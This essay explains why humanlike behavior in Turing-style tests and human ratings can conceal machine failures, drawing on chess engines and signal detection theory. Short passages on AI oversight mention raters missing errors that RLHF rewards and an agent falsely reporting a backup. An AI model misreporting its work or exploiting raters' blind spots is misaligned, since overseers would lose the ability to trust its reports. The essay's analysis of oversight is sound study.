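# When humanlike behavior hides machine failures from human judges

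## Looking human and being competent

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, found that chess players who faced a hidden opponent usually took Maia, a program built to play like a person, for a human. This shows little about how well Maia plays, because a beginner who gives away a rook for nothing is also human, and the players had to identify the kind of opponent they faced, not grade its moves.

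The same gap appears well beyond chess. In an imitation test, better known as a Turing test after the mathematician Alan Turing, a judge must say whether behavior comes from a human or a machine. If the judges can do no better than guess, the machine is indistinguishable from a human for those judges on those tasks. Many people have treated this as a mark of machine intelligence. People make a looser version of the same inference in daily life when they assume that a program that writes like a capable person probably has a capable person's skill. The inference usually works with people because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who explains a tax rule clearly can usually apply it to the next case. But developers can train a machine only to resemble a person, and that machine may lack the skills a person would have.

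### Origin and correctness

Who produced a piece of behavior and whether it is right are separate questions. In one of the sample exchanges Turing (1950) gave for a conversation test, the questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the respondent answers 105,621. The correct total is 105,721, so the respondent seems to have forgotten to carry a one.

To a judge of origin, the delay and the slip both suggest a person. To a rater, who decides whether an output is correct or which of two outputs is better, the delay hardly matters, but the slip makes the answer wrong, so the same error that helps the answerer pass for human counts against it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that contains the specimen sum, Turing remarked that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A pocket calculator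 gets every sum right but would not pass for a person.

Competence here means getting a task right across the cases that matter, including the rare and hard ones. A driver who has only commuted on dry roads may look as smooth as any other, but their competence also depends on how they would handle black ice and a child running out between parked cars.

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. For example, a kitchen scale might read low whenever its battery runs down. An owner who knows this can work around it, but a guest who bakes with the scale once will get a bad cake. People are familiar with human failure modes, so they expect a tired colleague to skip a line or misread a digit. A machine may also fail in ways that humans don't, and nobody thinks to look for those failures.

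A system is brittle if it handles ordinary cases reliably but is liable to fail badly after a small or unusual change. A tourist who has memorized one sentence for ordering coffee is brittle in this sense. The tourist can order in a good accent but can't answer when the waiter asks whether the coffee is to drink here or take away.

### Turing's two games

Turing first described an imitation test in 1948, using chess. The description comes at the end of *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was not published during his lifetime. Computers were scarce, so Turing proposed a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules step by step with pencil and paper, producing the effect of a computer. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the passage in full. In the test, A and C are "rather poor" chess players, and B operates the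 paper machine. C plays against either A or the machine, with the moves sent between two rooms, and has to work out which opponent it is.

Turing made a modest claim for this game: C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing". He added that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment. He described the quality of the machine's chess only as "not very bad".

Scholars explain the choice of poor players differently. Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, interprets it as a way to exclude experts, who would recognize the machine too easily. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, focus on the human contestant. Weaker players find their moves mostly by searching through possibilities, whereas stronger players rely on recognizing familiar positions, so a weak player's chess resembles a program's. In their interpretation, the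 game shows a person behaving rather like a machine as much as it shows a machine behaving like a person, and C's confusion does not establish that the machine is intelligent. In both accounts, the outcome depends heavily on who judges and which human the machine is compared with.

Turing would not have minded that dependence. In the same passage he held that how intelligent people consider something depends as much on their "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. An observer who has worked out the rules behind a machine's behavior is unlikely to be tempted to call it intelligent, while one who hasn't may well do so.

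The 1950 version replaced chess with typed conversation on any subject. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and must say which is which. The machine is meant to cause a wrong identification, and the person is meant to help the interrogator. Turing introduced the game through another one, played by a man and a woman, in which the man tries to pass for a woman. By his standard, the machine does well if the interrogator is wrong at least as often as in that game.

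Turing claimed more for conversation than he had for chess. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and offered the game as its replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes his prediction that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Later writers often treat this forecast as the pass mark, but Turing left the length of the questioning and the required success rate open. A machine that just met the forecast would still be some way from indistinguishable, since an interrogator who guesses is right 50 percent of the time. Turing meant success to count in a machine's favor, but he did not count failure against it, because he allowed that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and do badly in the game.

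In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing added some practical rules. A jury of people who were not experts on machines would judge many times, sometimes facing a real man, so that they could not just answer "machine" every time. The machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like" (Turing, quoted by Łupkowski), such as waiting before it answered or making spelling mistakes. Spelling mistakes don't make a machine more competent, but Turing allowed them because the jury had to decide only whether the answers came from a man or a machine.

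### What a pass is evidence of

Shieber (2004) explains the logic of the Turing test by analogy with a ruler. We can find out whether something is a meter long by comparing its length with that of an object that is a meter long. Similarly, we can find out whether something is intelligent by comparing it with something intelligent. Everyone agrees on which property to compare when measuring length, but there is no such agreement for intelligence, and most of the philosophical dispute about the test is over what exactly the judge has compared.

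The philosopher James Moor defended the Turing test as a source of inductive evidence and denied that it defined intelligence. On his view, a machine that passes a rigorous test gives us good grounds to infer that it is intelligent, but later evidence can change that conclusion. We would withdraw it if we learned that a hidden person had been operating the machine by remote control, and poor performances in later games would count against it. This is a sensible way to treat almost any test. It also lets the strength of the evidence vary, so many long sessions with skilled interrogators are much better evidence than one short chat with a careless one.

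Douglas Stalker made the most serious reply to Moor in 1978. Passing the test is evidence for whatever best explains it, and Stalker thought the machine's merely following a particular computational procedure explained it better than intelligence did. Moor answered that intelligence explains a pass at least as well. Neither side seems to win for machines in general, since a machine could be intelligent by following a procedure. Stalker's point is stronger when the procedure was designed for imitation. If developers trained a program to reproduce what people do, that training already explains why it resembles them, and it gives us reason to expect competence only where people were competent and the program copied them well. Such a program will still have some competence, because predicting what a good player or writer does next is not easy.

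Proudfoot raises a different objection to Moor. Turing wrote in 1948 that intelligence lies partly in the observer's response, and if he meant it, there is no observer-independent fact about intelligence for the evidence to support. Proudfoot may be right about Turing, but the objection does not apply to competence, because a sum is right or wrong regardless of how anyone feels about the machine that produced it.

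In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block challenged the inference from passing the Turing test to being intelligent. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calls his argument the strongest one against the test. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type at each point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers might base the replies on what somebody's Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine only looks up the next line. It would pass any test of an hour or less, but in Block's view it "has all of the intelligence of a toaster". If such a machine is possible even in principle, passing the test cannot logically guarantee intelligence.

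Turing had an answer to machines of this sort before Block described one. According to Proudfoot, who follows the historian Jack Copeland here, Turing's remarks in 1952 suggest that nobody could build such a table with the storage available, and that if somebody did, finding each reply would take years. An estimate by Drew McDermott, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports the objection about storage. He estimates that a table for just 50 conversational exchanges would need about $10^{22278}$ entries.

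Shieber turns this practical objection into a two-step argument. The first step infers a general ability from a sample. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, and judges draw $k$ of these lines at random. The chance that the machine does well on more than three quarters of the draws is below $e^{-k/16}$. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 draws and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. So a machine that keeps passing almost certainly has an ability that extends beyond the questions it was asked.

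The second step rules out memorization as the source of that ability. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and a table needs an entry for each. Shieber estimates, very generously, that the accessible universe could store at most $10^{200}$ bits. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so even a table of that size could only cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Any physical machine that can converse competently for longer, on any topic, must be doing something other than looking up the answers. Shieber claims only that this defeats Block's argument; some other objection to the test might still succeed.

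Shieber's argument seems convincing as a reply to Block, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a machine is competent. His bound assumes that judges draw their questions evenly from everything anyone could ask, whereas real judges tend to start from what people ordinarily talk about. The bar is also low, since a machine can do well on half of all inputs, or even 80 percent, and still fail on a great many. Small samples also easily miss rare failures. A machine that fails on one input in a thousand will get through 100 random draws without failing about nine times in ten.

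Block's machine is unusual because it has a sensible reply to everything within its hour, so its conversation is competent whether or not the machine is intelligent. The realistic worry is a program with only part of the table, which does well when the questions fall on stored material and badly when they fall outside it. Another of Block's examples, which Shieber quotes, is closer to that case. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other. Both opponents see brilliant chess, but if one of them leaves, Jones has no idea what to play against the other.

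Robert French argued in 1990 that the test measures likeness to humans. Passing it, French wrote, is a guarantee "not of intelligence, but of culturally-oriented intelligence". The argument rests on questions that tap associations people pick up by living a human life in a particular culture. French expected English speakers in the developed world to agree that "Flugblogs" is not a good name for a breakfast cereal, that "Flugly" is a good name for a teddy bear, and that pens make better weapons than grand pianos make wheelbarrows. French thought a machine without their experience would answer differently and be detected. Reaction times would also expose it, because people recognize a word faster when a related word comes just before it, and an interrogator who knew the typical figures could check for the effect. None of this has much to do with being intelligent, and French concluded that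 the test was nearly useless because no machine would ever pass it.

That prediction now looks wrong. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, report that a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of human writing, passed a five-minute conversation test. French's underlying point has more support. Jones and Bergen themselves regard the test as fundamentally one of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. Eisma and colleagues reach a similar view from chess, where a program far stronger than any human can pass only by choosing the kind of inferior moves people make.

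The best defense of the test against French starts by granting his point. Human intelligence is a kind of intelligence, so whatever has it is intelligent, and Turing never claimed that the test would detect every other kind. Conversation also draws on many skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists memory, simple arithmetic, the rules of games and some grasp of national politics among the things an interrogator can probe, and calls it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the game and bad at everything else. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) conclude in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that testers should make the game harder. In their experiments a language model passed a simple version, a two-minute chat with one partner, but failed when judges had five minutes, talked to a person and the model side by side, and earned a bonus for the right verdict.

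This reply works only for what the judge asks about. If a judge asks about arithmetic and the machine can't do it, the failure will show. But even in a harder test, the judge still has to decide which player is human, so a machine hurts its chances by adding two five-digit numbers instantly and correctly, and may improve them by forgetting to carry a one. French's objection therefore survives in a narrower form. A pass is evidence that the machine has the abilities a human would have shown under the same questioning, at about the human level, but it is weak evidence about cases that nobody raised.

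### Chess engines, ratings and votes

Chess is a good place to study the difference between looking human and being competent, because it has an outside standard of correctness. The strongest chess engines, which are programs that choose moves, play far better than any human. Stockfish, the strongest available when Eisma and colleagues ran their experiment, searches through possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. Maia is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and it does not search. Its developers trained it on millions of online games to predict the move that a player of a given level would make, including mistakes. Researchers can also have a strong engine score the position before and after a person's move to measure how much the move worsened that person's position, but they have no comparable tool for conversation.

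Players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses, and changes more when the result is a surprise. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score, on average, $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 200 points thus predicts about 0.76 points per game and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Eisma and colleagues give Stockfish an estimated rating above 3600 and put the highest human rating ever at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. Taken at face value, this gap predicts that the engine would score about 0.98 points per game against Carlsen at his peak, but engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so the two scales may not match. An Elo rating also summarizes only average results, not how a player loses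 or in which positions.

Preference evaluations now use the same arithmetic to rank AI systems by which outputs people prefer. Typically, someone types a request, sees answers from two unnamed systems and votes for one. The organizers treat each vote as a game that one system won and calculate ratings from the results. The voter is a rater, since the question is which answer is better, but doesn't have to check whether either answer is true.

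Developers also use such choices for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which output people will approve. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its outputs score higher with the second. Errors that the raters did not notice do not lower the first model's score, and errors that they found persuasive raise it.

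## What detection theory says a passed test can show

A judge looking for a machine and a rater looking for an error have much the same problem. They have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether what they are looking for is there. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses, applies to both. It separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say they have found something. It also helps us work out how much we can conclude when a judge finds nothing.

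### Four outcomes and two curves

The signal is what the observer is looking for, either a machine (when judging origin) or an error (when judging correctness). All other cases are noise. The observer either reports a signal or doesn't, and is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Judge of origin | Rater of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Calls a machine a machine | Rejects a wrong answer |
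| Miss | Calls a machine a human | Accepts a wrong answer |
| False alarm | Calls a human a machine | Rejects a right answer |
| Correct rejection | Calls a human a human | Accepts a right answer |

The hit rate $H$ is the share of signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of noise cases that the observer reports as signals.

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, use the example of judging from someone's face whether they are angry. A deeper scowl is stronger evidence of anger, but people also scowl when they concentrate. If we plotted how often each depth of scowl occurs among angry people and among everyone else, we would get two overlapping humps. The standard model assumes that both are bell curves of the same width, with the curve for anger (the signal) further to the right. The observer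 picks a point on the scale and reports anger whenever a scowl is deeper than that.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When $d'$ is zero, the curves coincide and the observer cannot separate signal from noise. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the observer's threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive $c$ means the observer requires strong evidence before reporting a signal, and a negative $c$ means weak evidence is enough.

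We cannot observe either quantity directly, but we can calculate both from $H$ and $F$. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the noise curve peaks at $-d'/2$ and the signal curve at $d'/2$. Then $H$ is the part of the signal curve above the threshold, and $F$ is the part of the noise curve above it. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. This gives $z(H)=d'/2-c$ and $z(F)=-d'/2-c$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $d'$, and adding them gives $c$:

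$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

A rater who catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct answers has a $d'$ of 1.81 and a $c$ of 0.38, since $z(0.70)$ is 0.52 and $z(0.10)$ is −1.28. This rater can tell errors from correct answers fairly well but is somewhat reluctant to report errors. Researchers can do the same calculation with chess players' guesses about hidden opponents.

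The formulas give no finite value if an observer never raises a false alarm or never misses, because $z(0)$ and $z(1)$ are infinite. Researchers usually adjust the counts slightly to avoid this. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total number of cases, and adjusts false alarms the same way. With 20 hits out of 20, the corrected hit rate is 20.5/21, or about 98 percent.

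### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose two observers each see equal numbers of signals and noise cases, and both are right 75 percent of the time. One catches 75 percent of the signals and raises false alarms on 25 percent of the noise cases, which gives a $d'$ of 1.35 and a $c$ of zero. The other catches 95 percent and raises false alarms on 45 percent, which gives a $d'$ of 1.77 and a $c$ of −0.76. The second observer is better at telling signals from noise, but uses such a lenient threshold that the two are equally accurate. To improve their results, we would train the first observer to tell signals from noise better and ask the second to use a stricter threshold for reporting a signal.

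A hit rate on its own has the same weakness. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, discuss people who watch for rare events and report fewer of them as time passes. Psychologists have often attributed this decline to lower sensitivity, but a stricter criterion could also cause it. False alarms distinguish the two explanations, since they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion gets stricter. But many of these experiments produce almost no false alarms to begin with, so there is no room to see a drop.

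Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had language models play the imitation game against one another. The model acting as judge had to decide whether its hidden partner was another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the impostor, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught it in 36 of 38 games, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caught it in only 22 of 40.

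GPT-5.4's high hit rate came largely from answering "different" nearly every time. It also rejected 32 of 39 genuine copies of itself, whereas Claude rejected 1 of 40. With these errors included, GPT-5.4 has a $d'$ of about 0.7 and Claude about 2.1. Claude therefore seems to be the better judge, although the comparison is imperfect because Gemini had to imitate a different model in each case and the samples are small.

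Some researchers average the two rates of correct answers, as *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) does to get a detectability score that runs from 0.5 for a good imitator to 1 for an easily detected one. The average has the advantage of not depending on how many machines and humans the judge met, but it still depends on the criterion. A judge with a $d'$ of 1.81 would score 82 percent with a neutral criterion, but only 55 percent with a $c$ of 2.16, which means demanding very strong evidence before calling anyone a machine. A machine can therefore come close to passing because the judges call almost everyone human, even though they could have told the difference.

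### Rare faults and the best criterion

Accuracy becomes even less informative when signals are rare. Suppose the rater with the 70 percent hit rate and the 10 percent false-alarm rate checks 1,000 runs of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools or software. The base rate, the share of cases in which the signal is present, is 2 percent, so 20 runs are faulty and 980 are sound.

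| | Rater reports a fault | Rater approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound runs | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

The rater catches 14 faults, raises 98 false alarms and approves 6 faulty runs. Only one report in eight concerns a real fault, so whoever investigates the reports may soon stop taking them seriously. But the checking does cut the share of faulty runs among those approved from 2 percent to about 0.7 percent. The rater's overall accuracy is 89.6 percent, which is lower than the 98 percent someone would get by approving every run without looking.

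How strict should the rater be? Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the standard formula for the criterion that produces the best results on average. If $p$ is the base rate, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, each compared with getting that case right, the best criterion is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{1-p}{p} + \ln\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right].$$

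The criterion rises when signals are rare and falls when misses are serious. A higher $d'$ reduces the influence of the base rate and the consequences of errors, because the evidence is clearer.

When both mistakes are equally bad, the formula implies that the rater should report a fault only if it is more likely than not. Sound runs outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1 here, so the evidence must be at least 49 times as likely to come from a faulty run as from a sound one. The best criterion is therefore 2.16. With it, the rater would be right 98.1 percent of the time but would catch only about 2 of the 20 faults. An employer who rewarded this rater for accuracy alone would therefore get very little fault detection.

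A miss is usually worse than a false alarm. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* gives the example of a pharmacy, where a false alarm about a pill may cause a minor disruption, while a miss may lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. The rater's actual criterion of 0.38 is best if approving a faulty run is about 25 times as bad as flagging a sound one. If it is 49 times as bad, that exactly offsets the rarity of faults and the rater should be neutral, catching about 16 of the 20 faults but raising 180 false alarms. We can't tell whether a rater is too lenient or too strict until we know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

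### What a score near 50 percent rules out

So far the observer has been a person with limited ability. We can find the most an imitation test could show by considering an ideal judge who knows exactly how often the human and the machine would produce each possible transcript. The judge is equally likely to face the human or the machine, and always names the more likely source.

How well this judge does depends on how far the two distributions of behavior differ. The usual measure is the total variation distance, or TV. It is half the sum, over all possible transcripts, of the difference between the probability that the human produces the transcript and the probability that the machine does. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no transcript in common. The ideal judge is right with probability

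$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{TV}{2}.$$

No real judge can do better on average than the ideal judge from the same transcripts. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, state the same result in terms of error rate: twice the ideal judge's error rate equals 1 − TV.

Now suppose that a machine behaves exactly like a person in 98 percent of sessions, and in the other 2 percent it does something disastrous that no person would do, such as deleting a customer's records. TV is then 0.02, and the ideal judge scores 51 percent. In 100 sessions split evenly between human and machine, about one will include a disaster. The judge identifies the machine in that session and answers "human" in all the others, which is correct for the 50 human sessions.

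Telling 51 percent from 50 percent takes a great many judgments. In $n$ judgments, the standard error of a score near one half is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A conventional test allows a 5 percent chance of a false positive and aims for an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference. For that, the true score has to be about 2.8 standard errors away from 50 percent. The ideal judge's score is only $TV/2$ above one half, so

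$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{TV^{2}},$$

which comes to about 19,600 judgments when TV is 0.02. Halving TV makes the number four times as large.

The number is so large partly because a score leaves out most of what the judge saw. If testers instead watched the machine for disasters, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one in about 150 sessions. Letting the judge watch the same contestant for longer would also help. Over 50 independent sessions, this machine would have a 64 percent chance of at least one disaster, which would raise the ideal judge's score to 82 percent.

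A score of 51 percent also doesn't show what the difference is. A second machine might never delete anything but differ very slightly from the human pattern in every session, perhaps by using a few more commas. If that difference gives a $d'$ of 0.05, the ideal judge again scores 51 percent. A rater would approve of this machine and want the first one shut down, but the score measures only how detectable a difference is, not how much it matters.

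Scores well below 50 percent are not evidence that a machine is indistinguishable from a human either. If judges label the machine "human" much more often than they label the person "human," someone could reverse their verdicts and be right most of the time. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) similarly treats Turing's game as a test of indistinguishability, not misidentification.

If testers look directly for failures and find none in $n$ sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 100 clean sessions, the failure rate could still be nearly 3 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean sessions.

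The rule assumes that the testers recognize every failure they meet. If they catch only 70 percent, the limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.3/n$. If they never recognize a particular failure mode, a clean record puts no limit on how often it occurs.

### When indistinguishable does mean competent

If a machine's behavior has exactly the same distribution as human behavior, we can validly infer that it is as competent as humans, because every event has the same probability for both, including every kind of failure that the behavior reveals. The inference is almost as good when the distributions are nearly identical, because the two probabilities of any event can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions. For example, if people botch 5 percent of tax returns and TV is 0.02, the machine botches between 3 and 7 percent.

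This guarantee is stronger than it may look, because nobody has to list the possible failures in advance, but it has limits. The machine inherits the error rate of the people in the test, so a machine that matches careless bookkeepers will make errors as often as they do. The guarantee also covers only what is in the transcript. An agent might report that it has backed up the files, in the same words a person would use, when no backup exists. The guarantee holds only for the mix of cases that the testers used.

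In practice, the bigger problem is finding out whether the distributions match. A judge's score can show that TV is at least a certain size, but it can't show that TV is small, because a real judge may be worse than the ideal one. Hashimoto and colleagues make the same point about any evaluation based on limited information, which may detect that a model is poor but "cannot certify that it is good".

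In their example, people choose evenly among 1,000 sensible replies, and a machine always gives the same one. A judge who sees one reply at a time and doesn't know which reply the machine gives can only guess, even though the distributions hardly overlap (TV is 0.999).

They found something similar in experiments with real text. They asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each headline seemed, using 100 headlines written by people and 100 by a language model. A simple classifier then used the average ratings to guess which headlines came from the model. When the model drew its words in the ordinary way, the classifier was wrong 29 percent of the time. When Hashimoto and colleagues adjusted the model to favor its more probable words, the error rate rose to 46 percent, close to guessing. From that increase, people would conclude that the headlines had become much more human.

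When the classifier could also use the probability that the model assigned to each headline, the result reversed, and the same adjustment cut the classifier's error rate from about 27 percent to 13 percent. The adjusted model produced safe headlines that were fine individually but covered too narrow a range. The study is from 2019 and tested much weaker models than today's, but with any model, raters who see single outputs cannot notice what it never writes.

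More exchanges help only judges that can use them. Mitropolsky and colleagues varied the number of exchanges in the games between models. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude's success as a judge rose from 40 percent with one exchange to 90 percent with three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, almost always took Gemini for a copy of itself, regardless of the number of exchanges. The kind of evidence also mattered. In a separate test, Claude's instructions ruled out cues of style and identity, and it caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 games, compared with 22 of 40 before. Claude had apparently relied a good deal on how Gemini wrote, which is weak evidence of what Gemini could do.

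Even ideal judges would need far more trials than most experiments have. If they were right in exactly 50 of 100 judgments, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 40 to 60 percent. A true score of 60 percent means a total variation distance of 0.2, so the machine could still fail fatally in one session out of five. A result "not significantly different from chance" is therefore much weaker than it sounds, and a small experiment is more likely to produce one.

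New cases are the hardest problem, because more judgments of the old cases don't help. A bookkeeping program might match human bookkeepers except that it always mishandles refunds in foreign currencies. If such refunds come up in 0.1 percent of the test sessions, an ideal judge scores 50.05 percent, and showing that this differs from chance would take nearly eight million judgments. For an exporter with these refunds in one session in five, the program would fail in 20 percent of sessions.

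One could try to avoid this by requiring a match under every possible mix of cases. Mitropolsky and colleagues define this standard as statistical indistinguishability, but say "there is no good way to test it" because there can be infinitely many situations to try. They prefer to let the judge choose what to ask, which makes the test practical but makes the result depend on those choices.

### Overseeing AI as a detection task

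Researchers now apply the same theory to people who supervise AI systems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight can work only if people reliably detect errors, and propose measuring both their sensitivity and their readiness to report. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score a verdict on unfairness as a hit or a miss, because the standard determines which outputs count as unfair.

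Oversight requires more than detection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for the human oversight that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In this framework, the success of error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. In detection theory, a radiologist who spots a mistaken scan report scores a hit even if they have no way to correct the report and so can't help the patient.

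The formula for the best criterion also applies to taking advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal, so being lenient means tending to accept what the AI recommends. A neutral criterion is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Leaning toward acceptance helps if the AI is more accurate and can hurt if the person is. This is again a base rate effect, because correct advice is more common when the AI is more accurate.

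*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) considers a person who works with an automatic alarm. The person should need less evidence to report a fault after an alarm than after silence, because the alarm has changed the odds. In the 1,000 agent runs, the odds against a fault are 49 to 1 before anyone checks, 7 to 1 once the rater has reported one, and 147 to 1 once the rater has approved the run. A second reviewer with fresh evidence should therefore need much less of it to report a fault in a run the rater reported than in one the rater approved.

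In Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments, participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not ensure that the person contributes anything meaningful, particularly when the system is far more capable.

AI systems can also be the observers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines language models that check recommendations and describes two ways a long, rigorous-looking record of the work might affect them. The record might make errors harder to see, which would lower $d'$ and with it the hit rate on planted errors (mistakes researchers insert to test the checker). Or each extra step might raise more doubt, which would shift the criterion toward rejection and increase false alarms on sound work. Counting only caught errors would miss the second effect or mistake it for an improvement.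 *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to a model's decision whether to act, where a hit is acting when it should and a false alarm is acting when it shouldn't.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the clearest illustration of what accuracy can conceal. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. A control group had no help. Three groups got a recommendation from an AI, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got only tools for exploring the evidence. The researchers had generated the AI's outputs with GPT-4 beforehand and set their accuracy at 70 percent.

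Accuracy and $d'$ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, $c$, did. Compared with the control group, $c$ was significantly lower with a plain recommendation (by 0.19), with an added explanation (by 0.34), and with the exploration tools added (by 0.21). In the group that had only the tools, $c$ was lower by 0.09, which was not a significant difference. So people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, and an evaluation that reported only accuracy would not have shown this change. People with a plain recommendation were also faster, averaging 29 seconds per puzzle, compared with 49 for those with only the tools.

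The evidence that the two kinds of help differ from each other is weaker than the title suggests. Only one kind differed significantly from the control group, but Benk and Miller report no direct test between the two. The plain recommendation and the tools alone differ by 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the difference could easily be chance. The explained recommendation stands out more clearly.

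The lower criterion also may not have been a harmful bias. The baseline criterion was about 1.16, which is very strict, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether this is good depends on the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error. Benk and Miller have in mind a forensic analyst who matches suspects to evidence, where a lower criterion would put more innocent people under suspicion. They also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted $d'$ but not $c$. But their participants were lay people recruited online, with varying knowledge of this kind of puzzle, and professional analysts may behave differently.

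## Experiments with chess players facing hidden engines

Chess players trying to tell whether a hidden opponent is a person or an engine can judge by the moves and sometimes by how long each one takes. An engine at full strength is easy to suspect because it plays better than any person. To pass for human, it has to make mistakes, and programmers have made engines do this in quite different ways.

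### Two ways to play badly

The easiest way to weaken a strong engine is to interfere with its choice of moves. Stockfish normally plays the move it ranks highest, but at a reduced skill level it occasionally plays a lower-ranked one. According to Eisma and colleagues, this produces superhuman play mixed with errors that make little sense. The method doesn't account for what people find difficult, so the engine might defend perfectly for ten moves and then fail to move an attacked piece that any beginner would have moved.

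Maia learned its errors from human games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) adapted the design of AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and trained it on human games from the website Lichess instead. They sorted the games by the players' ratings into nine bands from 1100 to 1900 and trained a separate version of Maia on 12 million games from each band. Each version estimates how likely a player of that level is to make each move in a given position. Training raises the probability of the move the person made, whether it was good or bad. If players rated 1100 often leave a knight undefended in a certain kind of position, the 1100 version of Maia will tend to do the same.

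Maia does not search, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding even a small search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving it the previous 12 half-moves (six by each player) raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move the person played. Stockfish matched 33 to 41 percent of human moves, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46 percent. Maia matched between 46 and 52.9 percent, and each version was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on.

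They also tested whether weakening Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it could search made it play more like a human, and found that it did not. Every limited version matched strong players better than weak ones, and one of the strongest versions best predicted weak players' moves. The experiment did not cover the other method, in which Stockfish plays lower-ranked moves, but there is no obvious reason to expect that method to produce more humanlike errors.

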